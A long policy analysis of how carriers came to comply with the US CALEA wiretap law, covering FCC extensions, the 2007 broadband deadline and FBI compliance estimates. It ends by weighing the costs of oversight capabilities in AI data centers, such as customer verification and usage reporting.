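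4. The FBI wrote a letter supporting the extension, on condition that the carrier kept to the schedule.
5. The FCC made the final decision.

A carrier with one busy city switch and ten rural switches where police had never run a wiretap could therefore install the wiretap software in the city and leave the rural switches until their next upgrade. The carrier would avoid ten separate installations, and investigators would lose little if past wiretaps were a good guide to future ones. Participation was voluntary, and the FBI estimated that reading the guide and completing the form took just over four hours.

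Carriers could petition without the FBI, but they needed more evidence. They normally had to get a letter from each of their switch manufacturers confirming that it could not supply, test and install the software in time and giving a date when it would. A carrier that could not get such letters had to explain why and make its case another way.

The FCC also broadened its grounds for finding compliance unachievable. In 1998, it had found that nobody could buy the equipment. Now it would also consider when the manufacturer could install and test the equipment, and whether the carrier had other upgrades planned around the same time. The FCC based this on statements in Congress that "reasonable" should allow for the gradual introduction of technology in the normal course of business. A carrier might therefore receive an extension even if its manufacturer was already selling the equipment.

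The FCC took longer than planned to review the petitions. Carriers that filed by May 31, 2000 could receive a preliminary extension to March 31, 2001, the date by which the FCC hoped to have decided every case. The FCC's *Common Carrier Bureau Extends Preliminary Extension Date for CALEA Section 103 Compliance* (2001) then gave landline carriers, more than a thousand of which had petitioned, until September 30, 2001. In August 2001, the FCC granted final extensions to a 22-page list of carriers. Each had a support letter from the FBI, and its extension ran until the date in that letter. The FCC told carriers that were unsure of their dates to call the FBI.

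In 1998, the FCC rejected the FBI's agreements not to sue partly because they would put the FBI in control of the deadline. Under flexible deployment, the FCC still made the legal decision, but the FBI effectively set the date for these carriers. The extensions did solve another problem with the agreements, since they legally changed the deadline, whereas under the agreements one agency would only have promised not to enforce it.

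The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General published the FBI's figures for the four rounds:

| Round | Technology | When carriers could join | Extension sought until | Carriers | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Landline and wireless | January–June 2000 | June 30, 2002 | 1,400 | 10,784 |
| II | Packet-mode | August–November 2001 | November 19, 2003 | Canceled | Canceled |
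| III | Landline and wireless | May–June 2002 | June 30, 2004 | 607 | 7,317 |
| IV | Landline and wireless | May–June 2004 | June 30, 2006 | 400 | 1,287 |

The FBI canceled the packet-mode round because there were too few technical standards. Without enough standards, manufacturers did not yet know how to build the product, so its installation was hard to schedule.

Between the first and third rounds, the number of carriers fell by more than half but the number of switches fell by only a third, so the average rose from about 8 switches per carrier to about 12. By the fourth round the average was about 3, and the total number of switches had fallen by 82 percent in two years. Most of the large networks, or most of their switches, had evidently left the program. The figures do not show whether those switches complied, because a carrier could stop filing for other reasons.

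### Who was responsible for the repeated extensions

The FBI complained to the auditors that carriers could delay CALEA by continuing to ask the FCC for more time. Some carriers did ask repeatedly. In its 2004 guide, the FBI noted that participants might already have received two extensions of two years each and be seeking a third.

An industry representative replied that the FBI itself had proposed flexible deployment to the FCC. The FCC had approved the extensions in conjunction with that program, and hundreds of them had been "good enough at the time" for the FBI.

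The industry had the better argument for the first round of extensions. The FBI designed the program, invited carriers to join and wrote letters supporting their extensions. It also benefited by learning where the compliant switches would be, which let it put the busiest areas first.

By the third round, the FBI no longer supported every carrier's petition for an extension. It told Verizon, BellSouth and SBC that it would not support theirs because they had refused to accommodate law enforcement's high-priority needs. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General dates this notice to April 28, 2003, ten months after the deadline the companies wanted to extend. Within months, the FBI was negotiating with all three over activating their old switches.

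SBC's petition shows why an outsider could not easily tell delay from a genuine technical problem. SBC expected the FBI to argue, based on tests with a small rural carrier, that SBC could install wiretap software for its Siemens switches by June 2002. SBC replied that its own network was very different in size, design and security, and that it had worked on the software for over a year without resolving significant issues. It also pointed out that CALEA does not let the government dictate how a carrier designs its network. The tests showed that the software could work on another carrier's network, but SBC was best placed to judge whether it would work on its own, and SBC was also the company asking for more time.

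In March 2004, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC for new rules, including criteria for extensions. That December, the Congressional Research Service (2004) reported that the FCC had granted many waivers of the June 2002 deadline and that implementation was still incomplete. The FCC did not narrow the availability of extensions under section 107(c) until 2006.

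### Why nobody was sued

As of March 2006, the FBI had never asked a court to enforce CALEA against a carrier. It told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that old switches were exempt and that extensions covered the newer ones. FBI officials thought they could not sue carriers for failing to do what the law did not currently require.

The explanation about newer equipment was weaker after the second round of extensions expired on June 30, 2004. The FCC had not ruled on petitions for a third round, and an industry representative argued that this left carriers without protection from lawsuits. But the FCC had said in 2002 that it expected carriers to comply by the deadline or have "a pending or granted petition". A carrier with a pending petition could reasonably cite that statement in its defense, although the FCC did not say that filing a petition would itself extend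 the deadline.

The same industry representative drew a much broader conclusion from the lack of lawsuits, arguing that the Justice Department must never have had a case in which it could prove that a carrier had violated CALEA and that important evidence was being lost as a result.

State and local police told the auditors that they did not spend time and money getting a court order for a wiretap if they already knew the carrier could not carry it out. One local official said a judge would be willing to call a carrier to account, but the hearing would take three months to arrange. Investigators needed the wiretap immediately, so they often used a traditional one without CALEA's additional features. The absence of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that carriers could do everything CALEA required, just as the number of failed wiretaps had probably understated the problem in 1994.

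Even a successful lawsuit would not have forced a carrier to comply quickly, because the court had to give it reasonable time and could fine it only for violating the resulting order.

In its 2004 petition, the Justice Department asked the FCC to establish its own enforcement procedures. FBI officials noted that the FCC had already used its general powers over telephone companies to enforce other technical requirements, such as letting customers keep their numbers when they changed carriers and improving emergency calls. Those powers would have let the government penalize a missed deadline without first finding a failed wiretap.

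## The single 2007 deadline for broadband and internet calling

In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband companies and internet telephone services and gave all of them until May 14, 2007, to comply. It later ruled that almost none of their equipment could qualify for the kind of extension that telephone carriers had used repeatedly.

### How the FCC brought internet services under CALEA

In their March 2004 petition, the Justice Department and two of its agencies also asked the FCC to declare that CALEA covered broadband and internet calling, even though Congress had exempted "information services" in 1994. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) did so under a clause that the agency had never used before, the substantial replacement provision. The clause lets the FCC treat a company as a carrier on three conditions:

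1. The company switches or transmits communications.
2. Its service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service".
3. Treating it as a carrier is in the public interest.

Some companies argued that a service had to be in widespread use to meet the second condition. The FCC decided that a service only had to replace a significant function of an individual subscriber's telephone line. In 1994, people used that line both to talk and to dial up the internet. Internet calling replaced it for talking, and broadband replaced it for internet access.

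The order covered companies with their own broadband facilities, and internet calling services that could both make calls to and receive calls from the ordinary telephone network. It did not cover a business, such as a café, that buys a connection for its customers to use. Even for a broadband company, CALEA applied only to switching and transmission, so email storage and web hosting stayed exempt.

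The 18 months began on November 14, 2005, when the order took effect. The FCC had not yet explained what the four required capabilities meant on a broadband network. In a separate Federal Register notice, it asked whether some classes of broadband provider should have to do less than others. The FCC released a second order, *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006), on May 12, 2006. Companies then had one year left, and the FCC said that some of the questions in its notice were still open.

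### What the FCC changed

| | Telephone phase | Broadband and internet calling |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The FCC moved it for everyone in 1998, then carrier by carrier | One date for every provider |
| Technical standards | The FCC counted forward from the date of the industry standard | No link to standards |
| Extensions | Up to two years at a time, with repeats | None for equipment deployed on or after October 25, 1998 |
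| Progress checks | Switch-by-switch schedules that carriers negotiated with the FBI | A report from every provider to the FCC |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits, which the FBI had never brought | Lawsuits, plus penalties that the FCC said it could impose itself |

Some companies wanted separate deadlines for broadband and internet calling. Others wanted the deadline to depend on a company's size, the completion of standards, or a ruling that CALEA covered a particular service. The FCC rejected all of these proposals, reasoning that companies with later deadlines would gain a competitive advantage and that criminals might move to their networks. It also expected a single deadline to give carriers, manufacturers and police a common goal and to speed up product development. It thought this would help small carriers most, because they had the greatest difficulty complying without standards or equipment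 to buy.

That last argument is doubtful. Demand from large companies may bring a product to market sooner, but a small company still needs time to buy and install it, and both had the same deadline. The case for ignoring the progress of standards is stronger. Industry groups write the standards, and they would have less reason to finish them if that started the compliance period for their own members. The Justice Department told the FCC that the industry had already delayed CALEA standards many times.

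The FCC acknowledged that standards for newer broadband technologies did not exist yet, especially for delivering information about who was communicating with whom. It still considered 18 months reasonable because standards for internet calling were complete or nearly so, some solutions would need only new software, and some broadband carriers could use "passive" methods, such as attaching probes at certain points in the network. But one telephone carrier had told auditors that manufacturers needed at least 18 months just to develop CALEA software. The schedule was therefore realistic mainly for companies whose suppliers had already started.

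The United States Telecom Association asked the FCC to start the 18-month period when the second order took effect, on August 4, 2006. That would have moved the deadline to February 2008. The FCC refused, but it agreed with the association that one date should apply to all broadband and internet-calling services.

Several companies argued that the FCC could use other laws to grant extensions for newer equipment, but the FCC declined to do so. As a result, only a very limited number of providers could apply for extensions, an FCC official explained in Urgent Communications' *FCC reaffirms CALEA deadline for broadband providers*. Everyone else could only petition under the cost test that the FCC had just tightened.

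### Progress reports and security plans

Law enforcement agencies had asked for a series of compliance benchmarks, with short extensions only for companies that agreed to meet them. Nearly everyone outside law enforcement argued that this proposal went beyond the statute. The FCC rejected it but accepted that it needed some warning of problems, since it would no longer learn about them from extension petitions.

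The FCC therefore required each provider to file a progress report, Form 445. The provider had to state whether each service already complied, whether it would follow an industry standard or its own solution, what problems it had with suppliers or installation, and when it expected to finish. The FCC shared the forms with the Justice Department and the FBI but not with the public. It described the form as short, although the notice on the FCC's *CALEA Monitoring Report for Broadband Access and VOIP Services* estimates that each response takes 1 to 80 hours.

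The forms were due on February 12, 2007, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *VoIP and Broadband Internet Access Providers Face Approaching Compliance Deadlines Under CALEA* (2007), a law firm's notice to clients. They could show the FCC which companies were likely to miss the compliance deadline, but a company with no working product by then had only three months left to find one.

The second order also gave providers 90 days from its effective date, August 4, 2006, to file their security procedures, which govern how a company handles wiretaps internally. That would have made the filings due in early November. But the White House budget office first had to approve new paperwork requirements, and the final deadline was March 12, 2007, according to Channel Futures' *VoIP Providers Face Regulatory Compliance Deadlines* (2007). This gave companies four extra months for what was probably the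 easiest part of the work.

### The power to punish a missing capability

The FCC concluded that it could enforce CALEA itself, rejecting the industry's argument that the government could do so only by taking a carrier to court. The Communications Act, the main federal law on telephone and radio services, authorizes the FCC to write the rules needed to implement CALEA. The FCC reasoned that it could enforce those rules like any others, with fines and orders to stop a violation. It wrote the four capabilities into its rules for all carriers and claimed authority over equipment manufacturers too.

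A lawsuit under CALEA would typically follow a failed wiretap. The FCC said it could act earlier, against any carrier that lacked wiretap capability, even if no agency had ever asked it for a wiretap. This addressed a weakness in the telephone phase, which had produced few failed wiretaps to sue over.

The FCC would still have had trouble proving a violation. Companies reported their own progress on Form 445, and the order did not require anyone to test the equipment. The FCC had also left the technical details to industry standards groups and allowed carriers to comply with "ad hoc or interim" solutions. Without a finished standard, a carrier and the FBI could disagree about whether such a solution was good enough.

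### Buying the capability from an outside firm

A company could hire a "trusted third party" instead of building its own wiretap system. This outside firm connects to the company's network, processes wiretap orders and delivers the results to police. The FCC described two versions. In one, equipment in the company's network separates the contents of communications from the identifying information, and the firm collects both. In the other, the firm receives everything mixed together and extracts what the court order allows.

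The second version gives an outside firm more private information. The FCC allowed both versions but kept the carrier legally responsible for its customers' privacy and for delivering the intercepted material on time, even when the firm it hired was at fault.

The FCC expected outside firms to save small carriers money by spreading the cost of a system over many customers. Evidence on actual prices is sparse. In a February 2007 discussion among network engineers, *What are other SPs doing about CALEA?*, one participant called every quote "cost prohibitive" and said even the most reasonable firm wanted a separate license for each device and probe. *CALEA options for a small ISP/ITSP* (Crocker, 2012) reports that a small internet provider paid $1,000 a month to rent a compliance device. The device had been in the network for years, but the company had never received a wiretap order.

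Some engineers tried to do the work much more cheaply. Karir's *OpenCALEA* describes tests of free software at Merit, a research and education network. The software ran on a server that cost about $2,500, including its network card. It picked out one data stream from among more than 2.5 gigabits per second of other traffic and lost less than 1 percent of the packets. The tests show that the basic task did not need expensive equipment. But the price did not include staff or additional sites, and the software's control system was unfinished. By 2012, Crocker thought the project looked dead.

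### The universities' $7 billion estimate

Universities ran some of the largest networks that the 2005 order might cover, and they published the most prominent cost estimates. Experts they hired estimated that switches and routers alone would cost at least $7 billion, according to The New York Times' *Colleges Protest Call to Upgrade Online Systems* (2005). Installation and round-the-clock staff would cost extra. Terry Hartle of the American Council on Education, the main association of US universities, said that even by the lowest estimates, compliance would add about $450 to average annual tuition.

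Dividing $7 billion by $450 gives about 15.6 million students, roughly the total US college enrollment at the time. The tuition figure therefore seems to include the entire purchase in a single year, although universities would normally use the equipment for several.

The GW Hatchet, a student newspaper, reported that the universities estimated the cost at $20 million to $30 million per institution. At that price, $7 billion would cover only about 230 to 350 institutions. The University of Illinois gave a lower estimate. It expected to spend $13 million replacing 2,100 devices, or about $6,200 each, in the middle of a $20 million network upgrade.

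These estimates depended on where in the network wiretaps would take place. University officials believed they would have to route traffic from every access point, including those in dormitories and libraries, through a central operations center before it reached the internet. The cost would then rise with the number of devices on campus. Government officials told The New York Times that universities would need to provide access only where the campus network met the outside world. In that case, a campus might have to change only a few machines.

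Wigen (2006), writing for EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, called replacing many switches and routers the "worst-case scenario" and noted that nobody yet knew the exact requirements. She also mentioned a large campus that had recently spent nearly $18 million on switches and routers in a network upgrade, but that figure was not an estimate of what CALEA compliance would cost.

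The universities argued more convincingly that the benefits would be small. Only 12 of the 1,442 state and federal wiretap orders in 2003 were for computer communications, and the Center for Democracy and Technology said the FBI had never reported difficulty with any of them. Campus staff could already install equipment for a particular wiretap when an order arrived. The number of orders may have been low partly because police never sought some, but it still made an expensive permanent system on every campus hard to justify.

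### The court ruling of June 2006

Universities, libraries, civil-liberties groups and companies including Sun Microsystems challenged the 2005 order (American Council on Education, *Brief for Petitioners*). The D.C. Circuit ruled against them two to one on June 9, 2006, in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*.

The challengers mainly argued that broadband is an information service, which CALEA exempts. The FCC had classified it that way under the Communications Act. Judge David Sentelle, writing for the majority, answered that CALEA is a different law with a different purpose. CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, so the FCC could reasonably apply it to the transmission part of broadband and exempt the rest. At the time, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they preferred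 another.

Judge Harry Edwards called the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook" in his dissent. CALEA defines an information service as one that a company offers "via telecommunications". He argued that if the FCC could separate the telecommunications part from any such service and regulate that part, nothing would remain of the exemption for information services. He thought the FCC could have covered internet calling, which does the same job as a telephone, but needed a new law from Congress to cover broadband.

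The universities lost the case but got most of the cost relief they needed. The court confirmed that CALEA excludes private networks, and it dismissed as premature their fear that the FCC would extend the requirements throughout a campus. EDUCAUSE's *CALEA Policy Frequently Asked Questions* told members that most campuses would be exempt and that the rest would have to comply only at their internet gateway. Most cost scenarios in EDUCAUSE's *CALEA Technical Frequently Asked Questions* involve replacing only the gateway routers. The $7 billion estimate covered much more work than most universities ended up having to do.

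### What happened on May 14, 2007

There was confusion in the weeks around the deadline. *CALEA Mania* (2007), a post on the security blog TaoSecurity, described companies of all sizes "scrambling" to prepare. In *CALEA*, a column for the trade paper Network World, Bradner (2007) wrote that it was "still less than clear just who has to comply".

There appears to be no public count of the providers that met the deadline. The FCC had asked each company whether and how it would comply but kept the answers confidential, so it is also unknown how many companies hired outside firms, bought equipment or built their own systems.

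The FBI used the forms to help decide which companies to test. From 2005 to 2007 it tested 12 providers that used newer technologies, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The auditors reviewed 50 deficiencies from four of the tests:

| Problem | Deficiencies |
|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 26 |
| Inaccurate data | 8 |
| Unusable data | 8 |
| Other | 8 |

One system did not intercept all of the target's communications. Another could not start a wiretap unless the target's modem and computer were already on. A provider could therefore have a wiretap system in place and still miss part of what a court order covered. These results cannot show how many providers complied in May 2007, because participation was voluntary, some of the tests took place well before the deadline, and the tests were meant to find faults that the companies could then fix.

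There is also little public evidence of enforcement. The Inspector General's 2008 audit of the FBI's compliance work describes tests, surveys and a help desk, but no penalty for missing the deadline. The FBI told the auditors that it could work to enforce CALEA only when police alerted it to a problem. But because the audit concerned the FBI, it is poor evidence of whether the FCC ever used its claimed power to fine a company before a wiretap failed.

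### Did the firm date make a difference?

The FCC kept the 2007 deadline, whereas it had moved the 1998 one. Without a count of compliant providers, however, it is impossible to tell whether broadband companies acquired the capability faster than telephone companies had.

Even if they did, the date would be only one possible cause. Broadband companies had almost no equipment from before 1995, so they had little reason to wait for a government payment. Telephone carriers in the 2006 audit had reported full compliance on the newer switches they had to pay for themselves, despite years of extensions. The rule about who paid may therefore have mattered more than the firmness of the deadline.

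Broadband companies also started from a better position than telephone carriers, which had no interception products to buy in 1998. The FCC had first set a date for packet-mode interception in 1999, so some manufacturers had been working on the problem for years, and outside firms were already selling the capability as a service.

The missing standards probably also made the 2007 date easier to keep. The FCC let broadband companies meet a general requirement however they could. This avoided another delay like the one over the punch list, but it also made it easier for companies to deploy systems that captured only part of what police needed.

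## How much wiretap capability the money and the time produced

The FBI produced a national estimate for telephone switches, but not for broadband networks. It believed that carriers had active wiretap software on 10 to 20 percent of landline switches, about 50 percent of wireless switches from before the 1995 cutoff, and 90 percent of newer wireless switches. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General published these figures in March 2006, more than eleven years after CALEA became law.

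By then the FBI had spent about $450 million on software licenses, about $93 million running the program, mostly on outside technical experts, and more than $40 million developing its own wiretap methods for switches whose carriers had no solution. The total was roughly $580 million, not counting what the carriers spent.

### What the estimate measured

The percentages were at least two years old. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had printed the same ones in April 2004, when FBI officials called them their best estimate, based on their dealings with the industry. The 2004 audit also describes them in two incompatible ways, first as shares of all switches and later as shares of the switches that already had the software. The difference is large for landline switches, since more than half of them had no software to activate:

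| Type of switch | Number | Software installed | FBI estimate of software active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landline, pre-1995 | 11,742 | 39% | 10–20% (all landline) |
| Landline, newer | 2,935 | 51% | 10–20% (all landline) |
| Wireless, pre-1995 | 317 | 85% | about 50% |
| Wireless, newer | 1,799 | 85% | about 90% |

In the 2006 audit's reading, the last column refers to all switches, so between 19 and 28 percent of the country's switches had active software. If the column refers only to switches with the software installed, the national figure drops to between 13 and 16 percent, and the landline figure to between 4 and 8 percent.

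### How the FBI inferred compliance

Carriers did not have to report how many of their switches complied, so the FBI inferred compliance from their requests for more time. About 1,400 carriers sought extensions in the first round of flexible deployment and about 400 in the last, and the FBI concluded that the other 1,000 had become compliant. Based on an industry directory, the program seemed to have included 80 to 85 percent of landline switches. The FBI counted the rest as compliant too, because the carriers that owned them had never asked for an extension.

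The auditors accepted this as the best available data but would not vouch for the result. Nobody had a complete list of carriers, because states license them and the FCC told the auditors that state records were not always up to date. The 400 carriers in the last round were not necessarily among the original 1,400, so the difference between the two numbers did not show how many had finished. A carrier might also have stopped filing without complying because it expected never to receive a wiretap order, and the FCC said it could not distinguish such carriers from those that had complied.

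The exemption for old equipment creates another problem, because a carrier with only exempt switches did not need an extension. The FBI's numbers suggest that this mattered. Between the first and last rounds, the number of switches in the program fell by about 9,500. Even if every wireless switch in the country left, at least 7,400 or so of those were landline switches, which is half the national total. If leaving meant complying, the landline compliance rate should have been at least 50 percent, not 10 to 20 percent.

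The carriers' own counts also fit poorly with the FBI's estimate. The five landline carriers that gave the auditors figures by age of switch together reported 2,909 compliant switches. Those alone would be 20 percent of the landline switches in the FBI's data, which is the top of the estimate's range. Either the other landline carriers had almost no compliant switches, or the five overstated their progress, or the FBI's estimate was too low.

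### The December 2005 survey

In 2004 the auditors had advised the FBI to collect actual counts. The FBI replied that it could not compel carriers to provide them, but it sent carriers a voluntary survey at the end of 2005. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 258 carriers responded with information on 3,858 switches and reported that 1,530 of them, or 40 percent, could not deliver a CALEA wiretap.

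A flow chart in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's 2008 audit shows where those switches fell short:

| Question | Switches that failed | Share of the shortfall | Switches left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the carrier installed the software? | 169 | 11% | 3,689 |
| Had it activated the software? | 151 | 10% | 3,538 |
| Could its staff use the software for police? | 1,210 | 79% | 2,328 |

Missing software therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the shortfall. For almost four-fifths of it, the carrier had installed and activated the software but had not trained its staff to use it or otherwise made it available to police. It is unclear what making it available involved, so some of the 1,210 switches may have had a technical fault as well.

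A police official also gave the auditors examples of switches that could carry out a wiretap but whose technicians did not know how to turn the function on. Other officials complained that carriers interrupted wiretaps by upgrading switches overnight without warning. But a carrier representative said that about half of the complaints the carrier investigated came from police having trouble with their own collection equipment.

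Training was probably one of the cheaper things to fix, because the FBI's agreement with Verizon covered training, testing, security changes and activation for an average of $2,530 per switch in the 2006 audit. But the FBI's usual measure of progress would not have shown the problem, because its national estimate counted a switch as compliant once the software was active. By that measure, 92 percent of the switches in the survey complied, compared with 60 percent by the measure that matters to an investigator.

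Neither percentage represents the whole country. The survey covered about 19 percent of the roughly 20,000 switches that the FBI thought existed, and carriers that had done the work had more reason to reply. The survey must also have missed at least part of some of the largest networks, because the eight carriers that gave the auditors switch counts owned 6,292 switches between them, more than the survey covered. The national rate would be 12 percent if every switch outside the survey failed and 92 percent if they all worked.

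### The shift to wireless phones

While the FBI negotiated over landline switches, the people it wanted to wiretap were moving to mobile phones. In the federal courts' annual counts, portable devices were the target of more than 75 percent of wiretaps for 2002 and 88 percent for 2004. Homes were the target of 5 percent of the 2004 wiretaps and businesses of 2 percent.

Even on landlines, police seldom asked for the features CALEA had added. Four landline carriers in areas with many wiretaps told the auditors that these features were required in 6.25 percent, 3.5 percent, 1.2 percent and less than 1 percent of their intercept orders from 2002 to 2004. Officers' reasons included high fees, carriers that did not comply, and cases in which a traditional wiretap was enough.

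The carrier with the lowest figure reported full compliance on all its switches, old and new. Police could get the features from that carrier but hardly ever requested them, which suggests that missing capability was not the main reason for low demand, though price may have been.

The FBI nevertheless planned to spend its last $45 million on landline equipment, first at the large regional companies and then at smaller ones such as Cincinnati Bell and Alltel. This was partly because the law set up the fund mainly to pay for equipment from before 1995, and by the FBI's count 97 percent of that equipment was landline. Focusing on older equipment made sense when Congress wrote the law, but it met investigators' needs less well each year.

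The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported that, after the auditors objected, the FBI agreed to re-examine the plan. But Congress took the money back in 2007.

### What police gained

Police valued the software where it worked. Before CALEA, officers and carrier staff had to be present at the switch, and intercepted data could take weeks to arrive. With the new software, a carrier could start a wiretap anywhere in its network from a central location. A New York official said his agency could now begin tapping a wireless phone within a day, and that carriers could run more wiretaps at once. These accounts come from interviews, and the auditors did not time any wiretaps, but carriers, which had less reason to praise the law, described the same change.

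Police also had to pay more. Officers and carriers said a traditional wiretap cost about $250 and one with CALEA features about $2,200. Of 82 agencies that told the auditors they conducted electronic surveillance, 31 said carriers' fees limited how much they did. Some fees seemed arbitrary. For a 30-day wiretap, one wireless carrier charged a Nevada agency $600 and two California agencies $1,775 and $2,600.

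An agency also needed a way to receive the data. Two landline carriers told a California agency that they complied with CALEA, but that it would have to install a dedicated high-capacity line to each of their switches. Installation alone would have cost $292,500 for about 225 switches, and about 70 percent of the agency's wiretaps were on wireless phones, so it used traditional wiretaps instead. A national count of compliant switches could still have included all of these.

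### How much harm the delay did

The auditors concluded that the slow progress on landlines had apparently had a limited effect on criminal investigations. They had looked for harm in several places:

- **Wiretap totals.** Courts authorized 1,058 criminal wiretaps in 1995 and 1,359 in 2002. The delay evidently did not cause a collapse, but nobody counted the wiretaps that police had wanted and never requested.
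- **Meeting records.** The FBI told the auditors that state and local officers had described significant problems at its technical forum. The auditors found no significant mention of them in the minutes, and the FBI said that nobody had written the comments down.
- **Failed wiretaps.** An FBI file of 57 cases from across the country included 23 failures. None involved a landline. Sixteen involved push-to-talk phones and three involved internet calling. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General noted that the carriers concerned had since found a solution or hired an outside firm.
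- **Agencies that did no surveillance.** Of 641 agencies that had conducted none in 2004, 82 percent said they had not needed it and 23 percent said they could not afford it. Only eight agencies, about 1 percent, said that a carrier had been unable to do it.

The last item is the most informative because it comes from agencies that the other sources would miss. It is still weak evidence about serious cases, because the agencies were all state or local and most would rarely have investigated crimes that justify a wiretap. The FBI chose the 57 cases itself, but it had good reason to include any landline failures it knew of, so the lack of such failures supports the auditors' conclusion.

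That conclusion applies only to landlines, though. In an FBI survey of 120 officers in 2003 and 2004, 49 percent thought criminals were evading surveillance by using wireless phones and 42 percent by using the internet. Only 21 percent mentioned telephone company features such as call forwarding, which had been among the FBI's main examples in 1994.

### Capability that stopped working

Carriers could also lose the capability after installing it. Savage (2010), in *U.S. Pushes to Ease Technical Obstacles to Wiretapping*, reported that one major carrier left more than 100 court orders unexecuted during an eight-month outage that began in late 2008. In 2010 another major carrier had interruptions of nine days to six weeks and could not comply with 14 orders. Its system typically failed when the carrier upgraded its network, according to a law enforcement official. The FBI sent engineers to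 help both companies and was spending about $20 million a year on such work.

Officials told Savage that nobody ever used the available fines, because investigators needed the carrier's technicians to cooperate. Caproni (2011), then the FBI's general counsel, told Congress in *Going Dark* that when a carrier could not carry out an order, the FBI had to choose between suing it and building a solution itself. She said the FBI invariably built the solution so that the investigation could continue. The carrier then faced no penalty, because the FBI could no longer meet CALEA's conditions for an enforcement order.

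Both accounts come from officials who wanted more power over carriers and did not name the companies, so outsiders could not check the details. The pattern is still plausible because it follows from the incentives in the law. It also means that even an accurate count of compliant switches holds only for the day it was taken.

### Weighing the causes of delay

In their 2006 report, the auditors called the slow development of standards the primary reason landline work was unfinished. In their 2004 report, they had also blamed carriers for challenging the cost rules and submitting unreasonable estimates, and noted that the FBI had taken about five years to finish buying licenses. Both reports rely mainly on interviews and the order of events. Comparing different groups of switches is a better test, even with such rough numbers.

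The dispute over standards explains why everyone started late, but it cannot explain why landline carriers were so far behind wireless carriers. Nobody could buy compliant equipment in 1998, and the argument over the punch list continued until 2002. Wireless carriers waited for the same standard and the same court rulings as landline carriers, yet by the FBI's estimate they activated 90 percent of their newer switches.

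The payment rules explain more of that gap. In the FBI's data, carriers had installed the software on 85 percent of both old and new wireless switches, but had activated it on only about half of the old ones. The main legal difference was that carriers could wait for payment before activating it on the old switches. Landline carriers, which owned nearly all the old equipment, reported a similar split. The late deposits probably mattered less than the right to wait, since the FBI still had money left when most of the old equipment was inactive.

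Reimbursement was not always necessary, however. One carrier told the auditors that it had spent nearly $24,000 per switch on 747 switches. The landline carrier that reported full compliance also owned 747 switches, 634 of which were exempt. If the two are the same company, it spent about $18 million, most of it on switches it did not have to upgrade. By 2008 the FBI had also told the auditors that Qwest and SBC had deployed the software without reimbursement. One of the two had earlier proposed a price of $170 million. The audit does not date their work, so it is unclear whether they went ahead because Congress had withdrawn the money.

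This later work may have raised national compliance considerably. The FBI had predicted that agreements with Verizon, BellSouth, Qwest and SBC would bring roughly 90 percent of landline switches into compliance, and all four companies had done at least some of the work by 2008. But the paid agreements covered only 1,825 switches, the FBI tested none of them, and the 2008 audit contains no new national estimate.

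The effect of extensions is harder to assess. Newer landline switches were not exempt, and the FBI had paid to make the software free for most major brands, yet about half of those switches still lacked it in the 2004 data. Extensions legally allowed landline carriers to wait. But wireless carriers could also get extensions, and they had installed the software on 85 percent of their newer switches. One likely reason for the difference is demand for wiretaps. Among newer landline switches, 62 percent of those in areas with many past wiretaps had the software, compared with 43 percent elsewhere. Flexible deployment was meant to produce that pattern, so some of the delay was deliberate and probably hindered investigators little.

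Weak enforcement best explains the failures after 2008, when the original standard had long been settled and the telephone extensions had run out. It explains the earlier delay less convincingly, because every carrier that gave the auditors figures claimed full compliance on its newer switches, even though the FBI had not sued anyone by 2006.

To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know when the carrier installed each switch, when working software became available for that model, when the carrier activated the software, and when somebody first tested it successfully. The researcher could then compare identical switches that entered service just before and just after January 1, 1995. Their age and technology would be nearly the same, so a large difference in activation dates would suggest that the payment rule caused it. Comparing similar switches whose extensions ended at different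 times would show how much the deadline mattered. The FBI collected some of this information through flexible deployment, but it came from carriers' plans rather than test results.

Even complete records could not show what lawsuits would have achieved, because there were none, or how CALEA would have worked if Congress had provided the full $500 million in 1995, when there was no standard and no finished software to buy. The causes also depended on one another. The dispute over the standard delayed the equipment, the lack of equipment justified the extensions, and the extensions gave the FBI its reason not to sue. With only one such program to examine, nobody can tell whether the rest would have happened without the dispute.

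## Who could pay for oversight capabilities in AI data centers

CALEA's payment rules affected both who bore the cost and how quickly carriers complied. A legislature that required oversight capabilities in AI data centers would face similar choices, and it would have to make them before knowing what some of the capabilities would cost.

### What four kinds of capability would cost

Proposals for overseeing AI computing mostly involve four kinds of capability:

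- **Customer identification** requires a compute provider to verify who is renting its machines.
- **Usage records and reporting** show an authorized body how much computing power a customer used, or that a customer trained a very large model.
- **Chip location checks** test whether a chip is in the place where its owner says it is.
- **Functions built into chips** measure or limit what a chip does, for example by counting its operations.

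In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers do the same. It estimated the annualized cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure assumes 25 providers. The high one adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, although Commerce thought that most of them did not resell cloud computing. The average cost per company is about $11,000 at the low end and $93,000 at the high end.

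Most of the work would be clerical. Commerce expected an employee to need about 20 minutes to check a customer and record the result, and 8 to 24 hours to prepare each annual certification. It did not include what foreign resellers would spend on their own programs because it could not estimate the number of resellers.

Cloud companies do not have to do any of this yet. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not finalized. The proposal was based on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked the one behind its AI reporting requirement in January 2025. There appears to be no newer official estimate.

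Usage records should be cheap to produce because providers already keep them. Providers log chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The Commerce Department estimated that reporting a foreign customer's large training run would take about 20 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 reports would take one employee about two months.

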